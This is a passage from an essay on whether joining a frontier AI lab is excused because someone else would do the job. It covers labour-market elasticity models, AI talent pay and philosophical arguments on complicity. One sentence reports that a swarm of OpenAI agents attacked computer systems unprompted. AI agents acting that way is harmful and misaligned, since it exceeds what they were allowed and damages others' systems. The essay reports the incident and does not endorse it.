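Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the most direct case against Anthropic's version. He reads Amodei as admitting that the company races to superintelligence to set a good example on safety, and says this leads other companies to copy the racing as well as the safety. He accepts that sloppy developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate for what is coming, so he thinks the trade is a bad one. In terms of the condition,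 he puts d low and h high. In his earlier *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he complained that the January essay ruled out doing very much on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) worries more about incentives than standards. A longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation shapes what companies find profitable. He also points out that Amodei, who is asking to slow the race, runs the company that is winning it and that is preparing to sell shares to the public. This point holds even if Amodei is sincere, because his company still has investors, and the argument relies on the company staying careful despite pressure from them.

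### The founders' reply

Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market pressure to spread them. He denies that it amounts to rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His main example of market pressure is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports similar effects among customers and in the media.

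If this works, the condition above is incomplete, because a lab can also lower the risk without displacing anyone. Let *r* be the fall in the chance of disaster from other companies copying the lab's precautions. Founding the lab then helps if s × d + r > h. With the earlier numbers and an r of 0.01, founding it helps as long as h is below 0.02, twice the previous limit.

Amodei says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that only the leader's conduct matters, but it also weakens the case for leading. Mowshowitz points out that a lab in second place could get some of the benefit while doing less to speed up the field. Whether the extra influence of first place is worth the extra acceleration is an empirical question. Amodei concludes that Anthropic's record "validates the overall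 strategy", but he has a strong incentive to reach that conclusion. Mowshowitz likes the recruitment story, but worries that candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic will praise whatever it is known for, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts talent.

Amodei also replies that refusing to build AI would hand it to authoritarian states. This supports having a frontier lab in a democratic country, but it is a much weaker argument for a second, third or fourth. If Google and OpenAI would have stayed ahead of China without Anthropic, then any leader Anthropic displaces would be one of them, and its founders have to show they would do better than Google or OpenAI.

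The use of outside evaluators is a recent example of influence. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. By November he had reported that the evaluators had started work and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. This is how a race to the top should work. But his September essay was partly a response to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. After that, other companies and the government might well have turned to outside evaluators without Anthropic's example. Anthropic may only have brought the practice forward, which is also how its founders describe its part in the arrival of powerful AI.

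## The view that replacement is only partial

Economists who study what happens when one more worker joins a labour market conclude that other people would have done only part of her work. How large a part depends on how employers and other workers react to a change in pay. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic held a more extreme view: they believed that advanced AI would arrive almost as soon without them.

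Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan wrote 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) at the request of the organisation's founders, MacAskill and Benjamin Todd. He set the ethics aside and asked how many more jobs of a certain kind are created, on average, when one more person joins the pool of workers for them. The answer would be zero if workers were fully replaceable and one if there were no replacement. In the textbook model of supply and demand, it is between the two.

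### Why one extra worker adds a fraction of a job

When someone joins a labor market, employers can fill their posts for slightly less, so the wage falls. At the lower wage, employers create a few more posts, and a few people who would have worked in the market go elsewhere. The wage stops falling once these responses have made room for the newcomer.

The size of each response depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded when the wage changes by one per cent. If e_D is the size of the demand elasticity (how strongly employers respond) and e_S is the supply elasticity (how strongly workers respond), then

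added jobs = e_D / (e_D + e_S)

If the workers are about equally good, the replacement share is the rest, e_S / (e_D + e_S).

In a market of 1,000 workers, one newcomer adds 0.1 per cent to the supply. If e_D is 0.5 and e_S is 2, the wage falls by 0.04 per cent. Employers then hire 0.02 per cent more people, which is 0.2 of a job, and 0.08 per cent of the other workers leave, which is 0.8 of a worker. The formula gives the same increase in jobs, 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2. If e_D is instead 2 and e_S is 0.5, the wage falls by the same amount, but employers add 0.8 of a job and only 0.2 of a worker leaves.

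O'Keeffe-O'Donovan accepts that no company would respond to a 0.04 per cent fall in pay, since changing a hiring plan takes time and money. But he points out that employers react eventually, and any newcomer might be the one who prompts them to. Suppose the firms in an industry ignore new arrivals until 1,000 have built up, and then create 200 jobs at once. Someone who joins without knowing how many came before her has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the creation of those 200 jobs. In expectation she adds 0.2 of a job, although almost everyone in her position adds none.

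### Quotas, hiring bars and everything between

In the model, wages and the number of posts can change, but in some occupations they can't. Britain trains a nearly fixed number of doctors and barristers each year, so a student who wins a place takes it from someone else. A minimum wage can have a similar effect. If more people already want garment work at the legal minimum than the factories will hire, another applicant doesn't increase the number of people employed.

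Some employers, by contrast, hire everybody who is good enough and leave the other posts empty. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had said that it struggled to find people who met its criteria, so O'Keeffe-O'Donovan thinks that anyone who took a job there added close to one whole job. His tentative conclusions by industry are these:

| Kind of work | His examples | Jobs added by one entrant | Why |
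|---|---|---|---|
| Capped number of places | Medical school, barristers | Close to 0 | The number of places stays the same |
| Transferable skills | Banking, consultancy | Less than 0.5 | Other workers easily move to other industries |
| Work that people strongly prefer | Charities | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | Other workers stay despite lower pay |
| Highly specialised work | GiveWell | Close to 1 | The employer can't find enough qualified people |

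The same person can move from one row to another. A British medical student adds almost nothing to the number of doctors, but once she qualifies, she enters something more like an ordinary market, for which he considers an estimate of 0.6 reasonable.

He credits Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI safety researcher, with the point that labour supply is fairly elastic in most narrowly defined industries. People with transferable skills take better-paid work elsewhere when wages fall, especially early in their careers. That puts most entry-level jobs below 0.5.

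O'Keeffe-O'Donovan also warns that economists have rarely measured the elasticities of particular industries. To see how employers respond to wages, a researcher needs a change in the number of workers that is unrelated to demand, and such changes are hard to find. Even good studies can disagree widely. Sullivan estimated in 1989 that the supply of nurses to a single hospital had an elasticity of between 1.3 and 3.8, and Staiger and colleagues later put it at 0.1. If the demand elasticity were 1, an extra nurse would add 0.21 of a job at a supply elasticity of 3.8, but 0.91 of a job at 0.1. Any precise replacement share quoted for an AI company is therefore probably not based on measurement.

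### Kuhn's case against relying on replaceability

In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Ben Kuhn draws on his experience in software and finance. He thinks employers commonly hire everyone who meets their standard. His example is Jane Street, a trading firm popular with people who wanted to earn money to give away. He says it was expanding as fast as it could find people able to do the work, so nobody lost a place because someone else accepted one. If such a firm did harm, a person who turned down a job there would leave it with fewer resources for doing so.

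Kuhn adds that replacement is incomplete even at firms that adjust their hiring to pay, and he uses the same ratio of elasticities to show this. He also argues that outsiders can seldom tell how a company makes its hiring decisions. He concludes that the replaceability argument usually fails or is impossible to assess, and that nobody should rely on it as a general defence of taking a job in an unethical industry.

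In a comment on the essay, Christiano accepted that joining such an industry has some effect, but he asked how a firm like Jane Street sets its bar. If people crowd into finance and the work becomes less profitable, the firm will raise its standards and some later applicant will miss out. So a company can truthfully say that it hires every qualified person while the sector still roughly follows supply and demand. He also disputed that our ignorance of hiring decisions favours an answer of one. Without better information about a firm, he would go by the elasticities.

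Todd, who also commented, put the usual figure at 0.2 to 0.8 extra jobs and thought this was too large for anyone to treat their direct contribution as negligible. The three differ little on the practical conclusion, since none of them thinks a typical worker's effect is close to zero.

Christiano's reply to Kuhn depends on firms having time to adjust. If a lab takes three years to notice that good applicants have become more plentiful and raise its hiring bar, each recruit during that time adds nearly a whole person to its staff. The delay would hardly matter in finance, but it matters more in AI, where many people expect the most important work to happen within a few years.

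### Where the displaced worker goes

In the example with an elastic supply, 0.8 of a worker left the market and presumably did something else. In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) uses the name "Simple Analysis" for comparing a person with her immediate replacement. He criticises this analysis because the person she displaces takes another job and may displace someone in turn. His "Sophisticated Analysis" adds up the effects of every step in this displacement chain.

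Suppose Ana takes a research post at a frontier lab that would otherwise have gone to Ben. Ben takes a university post instead, ahead of Cara, and Cara joins a start-up that would otherwise have hired nobody. The numbers are invented units of research:

| Post | Without Ana | With Ana | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Ben, 9 | Ana, 10 | 1 |
| University | Cara, 4 | Ben, 5 | 1 |
| Start-up | Nobody, 0 | Cara, 3 | 3 |
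| Total | 13 | 18 | 5 |

Ana's effect is 1 under the Simple Analysis and 5 when the whole chain is counted. Calculating her counterfactual impact also requires subtracting the effect of whatever she would have done outside the field. If all three posts are capabilities roles, whose main effect is to make models more powerful, she has sped up AI much more than we would conclude from comparing her only with Ben. But if the start-up works on safety, the largest effect of her taking a capabilities role is that Cara does safety research.

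Hardly anyone can trace a chain like this. Ana may learn who Ben is but won't hear about Cara. Todd nonetheless argued in the thesis that the consequences of the work itself typically determine which career is ethically preferable. He later wrote for 80,000 Hours that in the thesis he had also described the importance of replaceability as highly uncertain and variable from case to case.

Because of these chains, the answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the market. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan notes that a small firm in a competitive industry faces a very elastic supply of labour, because its jobs are interchangeable with jobs at other firms. Accepting an offer there adds almost nothing to the firm's headcount, since it would have hired somebody else. But if that person now works for a competitor, the industry has gained a worker. An engineer may therefore have sped up the field even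 if her lab would otherwise have hired someone just as good.

### Paying for work instead of doing it

The same model also applies to funding a post rather than filling one. Funding one more post adds e_S / (e_D + e_S) of a job, so the effects of one extra worker and one extra funded post always sum to one job. With the elastic supply of the first example, the worker adds 0.2 of a job and the funder adds 0.8. This supports part of MacAskill's advice to Sophie, the graduate he wanted to take a well-paid job and donate, because it suggests that money tends to be hard to replace when workers are easy to replace.

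Christiano (2013) was more sceptical of that advice in draft notes on whether to do good work directly or earn money to fund it. He imagines leaving a project to which he contributes value V for a job that pays S. He would spend the salary on hiring Alice, who currently earns S′ elsewhere and would contribute V′. His salary would pay for S / S′ people like Alice, so leaving is better only if V′ / S′ is greater than V / S.

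Suppose a researcher produces 10 units of research a year and could earn $300,000 in another job. If Alice would produce 6 units and costs $150,000, his new salary would pay for two people like her, who would produce 12 units, so he should leave and fund them. But if Alice is as good as he is, she can probably earn $300,000 too. He would then have to spend his entire salary to hire her, and the project would still get 10 units a year.

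Christiano considers people who expect to earn $20 million over a career in finance or technology, enough to employ several researchers for life. He asks why anyone of the same ability would become a researcher for a fraction of that. Many do take large pay cuts because they love research, but a donor can't attract them with money alone. He also thinks people who care about a project work harder and more creatively at it, in ways an employer can't monitor. He tentatively concludes that people trying to do the most good undervalue direct work.

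An AI engineer who hopes to offset a capabilities role by donating to safety research runs into the same problem. AI companies also want to hire many of the people her donations would need to fund, and her work helps those companies afford the salaries they offer.

### Which case fits AI researchers

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's reasoning suggests conflicting conclusions about AI. He expects demand for labour to be inelastic in knowledge industries, because employers have few substitutes for skilled people, and an entrant adds fewer jobs when demand is inelastic. But employers such as GiveWell or Jane Street are short of staff because the skills they need are rare, and in that case an entrant adds nearly a whole job.

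Recruiters say that very few people can build large AI models. One, cited in a South Korean newspaper article by 이, *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*, estimates that 1,000 people worldwide, or 2,000 at most, can develop and deploy a large foundation model. In Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese headhunter says that only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. These are guesses by people whose fees depend on talent being scarce, but the reason they give is plausible: researchers gain the necessary experience mainly by training large models, and few companies have enough chips to let them do it.

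AI researchers' pay is consistent with this view. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US census data on the employment of 42,000 AI researchers. They found that the top one per cent of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. Individual offers can be far higher, and Google DeepMind has offered packages of $20 million a year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Google, xAI battle for superstar AI talent, shelling out millions*. The largest reported figures call for some caution, because *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* relays both a report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years and a Meta spokesman's statement that such claims were false.

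If pay has risen this much and the number of people with the right experience has grown slowly, supply is inelastic in the short run. With e_S at 0.1 and e_D at 0.5, for instance, a new entrant of this kind would add 0.83 of a job, even though employers' demand is not very elastic either. We cannot infer e_D from high pay, though. AI-related job postings have reportedly grown by 21 per cent a year since 2019, and pay for AI skills by 11 per cent. When postings and pay rise together, companies usually want more people at every wage, but the rise is little evidence of how many more they would hire if wages fell.

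For the wider computing workforce, by contrast, *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) finds that wages have kept a remarkably stable premium over wages in the economy as a whole, while the number of workers grew faster than total employment. One would expect this if more people train for computing jobs when demand rises, so that supply is elastic over a decade or two. An ordinary software engineer at an AI company may therefore belong with the bankers and consultants, below 0.5, while someone who has led a large training run may be closer to 1.

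#### Poaching

The elasticity formula applies only to people who enter the field, and most of the famous offers went to people already in it. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading labs hiring from the same small pool. The Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI. Kommersant's *WSJ* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Andrew Tulloch was leaving Meta for Anthropic, less than a year after Meta had reportedly recruited him with $1.5 billion over six years. None of these moves changed the number of top researchers in the industry.

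Apple's experience shows a displacement chain. According to 이, Meta hired Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's team of 50 to 60 people working on foundation models, and about a dozen important researchers and engineers left Apple's AI organisation that year. Apple promoted Zhifeng Chen from within the team to replace Pang. When its head of AI stepped down a few months later, it hired Amar Subramanya from Microsoft. Apple filled both posts, so in a narrow sense their previous holders were replaceable. But Chen came from the team that had just lost its leader, and Microsoft then had to replace Subramanya.

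A move between labs can speed up the field in a way that a count of jobs misses, because the researcher brings knowledge that the old employer also keeps. Wallstreetcn reports that Chinese companies are paying for "recipes", such as how to mix the training data and which approaches have already failed. A single complete training experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan or more, so one recruit may save a company several expensive mistakes. A count of jobs also misses the disruption at the lab that loses people. Axios points out that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle teams, which slows that lab's work.

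#### Unfilled posts and new arrivals

If labs had posts that they could not fill, a recruit would raise the number of filled posts by close to one, but there is little public evidence on whether they do. *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026*, from a company that sells recruiting services, reports that specialised AI roles with a base salary below $200,000 take an average of 114 days to fill, and that senior research posts at frontier labs can take considerably longer. Slow hiring may mean that good substitutes are rare, but it can also result from a long interview process with many good applicants. The guide also cites a forecast by the consultancy Bain that the United States will need more than 1.3 million AI workers in 2027 and have fewer than 645,000. Such forecasts usually describe a gap at roughly current pay, and higher pay would close part of it.

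The labs are at least not hiring to a fixed quota. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold in 21 months, from roughly 940 people in late 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. But headcount doesn't show whether a company growing this fast is hiring everyone who clears its bar or turning away hundreds of people who would have done just as well. Knowing how often the runner-up for a post gets an offer anyway would help.

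More researchers are entering industry, which makes replacement easier. The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019, according to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a summary of the study by Akcigit and colleagues. More may follow. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed young scientists in the United States and found that barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. But the survey covered science in general, and some of those who leave universities will leave the country or never work on AI.

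High pay is also drawing students into the field. Wallstreetcn reports that doctoral interns in core AI teams at large Chinese companies can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, compared with an average of 10,000 yuan a month two years earlier. But recruitment now may reduce the number of new researchers later. In *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, 钟 (2026) cites a count of more than 80 professors who have left American universities for four AI companies, and observes that they can no longer train the next generation of researchers.

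New doctoral students take years to learn to run a large training project. For decisions that affect AI over the next two or three years, the relevant supply of researchers is the short-run supply, which probably responds little to higher pay at the top of the field. So the highest-paid people, whose departure would delay a lab the most, have the weakest claim to be replaceable. A junior engineer has a stronger claim, but the economics doesn't support assuming that she would be fully replaced either.

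### If AI does more of the research

A lab that can't hire a researcher may be able to run more copies of a model instead. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude wrote 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic published these figures while preparing to sell shares, and code volume is a poor measure of research progress. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, AI is not yet capable of recursive self-improvement, in which models produce their own successors.

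If models could do everything a researcher does, the supply of research labour would become very elastic, limited mainly by chips. Suppose the elasticity of demand (e_D) is 2 and automation raises the elasticity of supply (e_S) from 0.5 to 10. The extra work one person adds would then fall from 0.8 to 0.17 of a job's worth. Someone who said "it would have happened without me" would be mostly right, though their replacement would be software rather than another applicant.

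Counting human jobs would hide this change. A lab that can switch between people and models has elastic demand for human workers. It will hire more of them whenever they become slightly cheaper, so a newcomer may add nearly one person to the payroll. But she would do work that a model would otherwise have done. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan warned in 2014 that what ultimately matters is an industry's output rather than the number of people it employs, and automation makes that warning much more important.

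AI may instead make each researcher more valuable. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) sets out a mathematical model of professors who hire research assistants. In the model, AI reduces the need for assistants by taking over some of their tasks, but it also gives professors a reason to hire more of them by making them more productive at novel tasks. Whether professors hire more or fewer assistants depends on how well AI does each. If the same applies in AI labs, a researcher could become easier to replace and yet make more difference. Suppose the fraction of her work that nobody else would have done falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while AI tools raise her gross contribution from 1 unit to 10. Her counterfactual impact then rises from 0.8 units to 2.

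Whether people keep their jobs also depends on how much employers can expand. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, more because firms hire fewer people than because they dismiss them. With an elasticity of 4, it rises by only 0.7 points. AI does about a third of the work in both cases, but in the second, firms grow enough to still need nearly as many people. Frontier labs have been growing very fast, so for now they look more like the second case, but that could change if they run short of money or chips.

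Axios reports that some AI researchers expect their expertise to command a premium for only a limited and shrinking time, because AI systems may eventually do more of the work of improving models. If they are right, the people taking jobs at the labs now are harder to replace than those who will take them later, and have less justification for assuming that their work would have happened anyway.

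## The view that being replaceable is no excuse

Suppose the runner-up for a job at a frontier AI company would have done everything the successful applicant does. On the economists' account few jobs are like that, but the case isolates the moral premise of the replaceability argument, which is that an act matters only because of the difference it makes. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes alone, accept that premise or something close to it. Their critics think some acts are wrong even if someone else would otherwise do them.

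### George's job offer

The philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated the issue with a hypothetical chemist, George, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J.J.C. Smart. George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal.

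George therefore has a better excuse than most people who say that someone else would have done it. If he would do 6 units of weapons research a year and the other man 10, taking the job reduces the harm by 4 units and also helps his family. Williams thinks a utilitarian (a consequentialist who wants the greatest total well-being) would find it obvious that George should take the job, but Williams himself thinks this answer "would be wrong".

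Williams's point does not depend on George's guilt being enough to make taking the job the worse choice. If taking the job is otherwise for the best, guilt about it is irrational by utilitarian standards, and Williams argues that a utilitarian should give it no weight. A utilitarian who counted it would also have to count the discomfort that a prejudiced majority feels at the sight of a harmless minority. Williams also does not think George would set a bad precedent, since George is not a public figure and other chemists have probably made up their minds.

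Williams objects to what he calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they knowingly fail to prevent as for what they do. Under this doctrine, another man's enthusiasm for weapons gives George a reason to make them. Williams thinks it absurd to expect a person to drop a commitment he has built his life on because other people's plans have changed the utilitarian calculation. He calls this an attack on the person's integrity, by which he means the connection between someone's actions and their deepest convictions. The objection is still influential. *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, Venkatesh's doctoral thesis defending utilitarianism, sets out to answer three objections from Williams, starting with this one.

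Williams accepted that replaceability can matter. In his other example, a captain who is about to have twenty villagers shot offers to free nineteen of them if Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots the other one. Williams says the utilitarian is "probably right" that Jim should shoot, though wrong to treat the answer as obvious. He leaves open why Jim's case differs from George's, but suggests, among other things, that it may matter that the people at risk are real and present, rather than hypothetical, in the future or somewhere else. If that is right, a researcher who takes a job at an AI lab to keep out someone more reckless is more like George than like Jim, because she is mostly protecting people in the future and elsewhere.

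But integrity can't be the whole explanation. George's keen contemporary has no objection to chemical weapons, so he could make them without compromising his integrity. If the work is wrong for him too, it must be wrong for some other reason. In AI, the integrity objection applies to researchers who think nobody should be building more powerful models, but not to their enthusiastic colleagues.

### Glover on the scientist's excuse

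Jonathan Glover replied to Williams in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He also begins with a scientist who works on chemical weapons and says that someone else would do it if he didn't. Glover points out that few people would accept this excuse from a hired killer or someone who runs a gas chamber, even though somebody else could always be found to do the job. But he thinks the argument is hard to refute, particularly for consequentialists like himself.

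Glover separates the replaceability argument from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. If each bandit steals one villager's lunch, each has done harm. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, yet the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one lunch. By the same reasoning, an engineer who contributes a ten-thousandth of the work on a dangerous technology can't treat her share as zero.

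This reasoning doesn't answer the scientist's excuse, though. If more bandits were waiting to replace anyone who dropped out, each of the original hundred could say that the villagers would have gone hungry anyway. (Derek Parfit later analysed harms that people do together.)

Glover also doesn't think it helps to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. David Lyons had argued that a utilitarian who asks this must describe the act fully, including how other people would behave. The question then becomes what would happen if every scientist took such a job whenever an equally good scientist would otherwise take it, and nothing would change. If the description leaves out other people's behaviour, the test can lead to dangerous choices, such as a country disarming alone because it would be good if every country disarmed.

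Glover himself answers by looking for side effects. The scientist could be doing something useful instead, and a person who cares about that is more likely to find useful work than the other applicants are. If he refuses on principle, weapons research loses a little prestige among people who respect him, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and works as slowly as he can without getting sacked, he will have to deceive people all the time, and Glover doubts that anyone can confine such a habit to one part of life.

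Refusals may also build on one another in what Glover calls a spiral, as when some people sell a currency and others lose confidence and sell too. Suppose each researcher who refuses to work on capabilities leads, on average, to half a further refusal. One refusal then becomes two in total (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). The labs may fill those posts at first, but they will eventually run short of good applicants as more people refuse. Glover admits people can rarely tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the possibility of one.

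He also accepts that side effects will not always settle the matter. An unknown scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work might do better to take the job. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, attributes to him the view that an act that would really make no difference isn't wrong, but that such acts are less common than they seem. Most AI researchers have many more options than Glover's scientist or Williams's George, so the value of what else they could do counts more heavily against them.

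Glover considers the worry that this way of thinking would be disastrous if it became popular, because most people don't reason subtly and tend to favour their own interests. He replies that a morality can be correct even if people sometimes have to practise it in secret. That reply may be consistent, but it doesn't help someone who uses the excuse in public. A researcher with a very large salary should also be suspicious of her own reasoning if she concludes that she should keep it.

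### MacAskill's defence of controversial jobs

The second half of MacAskill's paper on career choice defends people who take morally controversial jobs to give their earnings away. He does not assume consequentialism. He grants that there can be reasons against harming people even for a greater good, but argues that these reasons often don't apply to jobs that other people are competing for.

One of those jobs is Sophie's post at the petrochemical company. Carbon dioxide harms nearly everybody slightly, whoever emits it. So if she adds nothing to the company's emissions, nobody is worse off, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill argues that the world's poorest people, if they understood this, would all ask her to take the job. He compares her to Jim, who makes no one worse off by shooting a man the soldiers would have killed anyway.

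A financial trader whose speculation makes wheat prices more volatile is in a different position. She will make different trades from the person she replaces, so even if the total harm is the same, she hurts some people who would otherwise have been fine. MacAskill thinks her career can still be justified if the harm is a side effect that she foresees but does not intend, and if one of two further conditions holds:

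- She does less harm than her replacement would have done. She is then like someone who diverts a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one.
- She does as much harm or more, but does far more good with her donations. She is then like a pilot who bombs a munitions factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die.

Doing slightly more good than harm is not enough in the second case. MacAskill thinks causing 100 civilian deaths to save 101 other civilians would be wrong.

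MacAskill tests this reasoning on Oskar Schindler, who ran factories that supplied the German army and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else would have. MacAskill challenges critics of controversial careers to explain why nearly everyone admires Schindler if working for an immoral organisation is always wrong. The case does show that such work can be right. But Schindler was unusual in that he sabotaged production and saved many people directly, unlike a person who merely does the job as well as the next applicant would.

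### The hitman

MacAskill does not extend the defence to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as those of hit men, concentration camp guards and child traffickers. He says that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring themselves to do such work, and that philanthropists who did it would damage philanthropy's reputation. He adds that the moral reasons against these careers that don't depend on consequences are usually much stronger.

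The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* argues that the practical reasons don't clearly separate acceptable jobs from unacceptable ones. People who think of themselves as good have done terrible things, and the drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses and schools. Bankers have a bad reputation in some places, and drug dealers have a good one in others. The post concludes that without a separate moral criterion, the replaceability argument could justify any job.

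Suppose a client sends two killers after the same man. If the first refuses, the second will shoot the man a minute later. The first killer shoots him and gives the fee to charity. He has shortened the victim's life by one minute and may have saved several people elsewhere, but almost everyone would say that he committed murder.

MacAskill's comparison with Jim may allow this hitman to kill, since the victim would have died anyway. If MacAskill's condition requires that every potential victim gets some chance of a benefit, it rules out the hitman, whose victim gains nothing. It still allows Jim to shoot, because each of the twenty villagers gains a 19 in 20 chance of survival before he chooses whom to shoot, and Williams says they are begging him to accept. But the condition also allows someone to become a camp guard in order to kill fewer prisoners, so it doesn't rule out all reprehensible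 careers.

In a comment on the Uehiro post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested another distinction, that reprehensible careers involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of rights, while controversial ones do harm indirectly. On his view, replaceability is relevant only to the indirect harms, which might be better attributed to the whole system than to any one person in it. Cholbi draws a similar distinction in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*. He counts torture, professional assassination and the development of ever deadlier germ weapons as wrong in themselves, though he admits that a precise criterion is hard to find.

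Cholbi does let people use replaceability to decline a chance to do good. In his view, a biochemist need not give up research she enjoys in order to lobby for a life-saving drug, partly because several of her classmates could lobby just as well. This is consistent with condemning the replaceable assassin, because he thinks people must avoid all wrongdoing but need only do their fair share of good.

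Glover is more willing to accept the consequentialist conclusion. He discusses the view that it is much worse to shoot a prisoner than to refuse when you know a soldier will then shoot him. He calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that falsehood may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that it puts too much value on keeping one's own hands clean when other people suffer as a result, and that it relies on a dubious moral distinction between acting and failing to act. The second criticism doesn't quite apply to Williams, who bases his view mainly on the difference between a person's own projects and other people's.

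According to Glover, we find the principle attractive because we confuse judging acts with judging people. If Jim says he can't bring himself to shoot, he shows an admirable horror of killing, though it has too much power over him. We would think less of him if he said he had read an article by Bernard Williams and wanted to preserve his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives.

This is persuasive about Jim, because nineteen lives depend on his choice, but less so about the hitman. A consequentialist can say that the man has a dreadful character and that the courts should punish him severely, because people who kill for money will usually do so when no second killer is waiting. But she also has to say that this killing did only a minute's worth of harm, and that the fee may have made it a good act overall. Most people will find it easier to reject the premise that an act should be judged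 only by the difference it makes. They can do so without thinking AI researchers resemble hitmen, who intend to kill and know that someone will die.

### Taking part in what others do

Many harms are caused by several people together. The Uehiro post replies to Chappell with the example of ten hitmen who each give a victim a dose of poison too small to kill alone. According to the post, all ten have a reprehensible job. But if the victim would have survived nine doses, every dose was needed to kill him, and none of the hitmen is replaceable. The example tests replaceability if there are eleven hitmen and ten doses are enough. Each hitman could then truthfully say that the victim would have died even without his dose, but it would be very odd if adding an accomplice had made all of them innocent.

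Some philosophers who write about complicity argue that being replaceable doesn't excuse taking part in a wrong. Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint project are accountable for what the group does, whether or not their own part made a difference. He applies this to the crews who firebombed Dresden, since the city would still have burned if any one crew had stayed behind. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. It depends on how bad the wrong was, how knowingly and freely the person contributed, how much the contribution mattered, and how far the person shared the wrongdoers' purpose. On this account, being replaceable might reduce someone's complicity but would not by itself remove it.

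Consequentialists can reply that complicity is a poor guide to what to do next. If George refuses the job to avoid becoming complicit in weapons research, the laboratory will make faster progress than if he had taken it. Lepora and Goodin can partly accept this, since they think people should sometimes become complicit to prevent something worse. They would add that George would still have to answer for his part in the research.

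Complicity also requires that the company be doing something wrong. If it is reasonable for a company to build frontier AI, its staff don't need an excuse, but if it is reckless, they share in the recklessness even if they are replaceable. So the argument about complicity matters most to employees who think their industry is behaving badly. Some people at the labs do think so, and they are also the most likely to say that someone else would do the job.

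### Whether an AI researcher could meet the conditions

MacAskill wrote about people who take controversial jobs so they can give money away. A capabilities researcher who keeps her salary can still argue that she does no more harm than the next applicant would, but she has no donations to offset any harm she adds.

Suppose she does donate. If the danger is a catastrophe that would kill nearly everybody, the potential victims are the same whoever holds the post, as they are with carbon dioxide emissions. This makes her more like the petrochemical engineer than the wheat trader. She still has to avoid increasing the danger, which is harder than MacAskill's example suggests. His charity example assumed that employers pick the better candidate, and an AI lab also tries to. If the harm comes from making models more powerful sooner, a better researcher does more harm.

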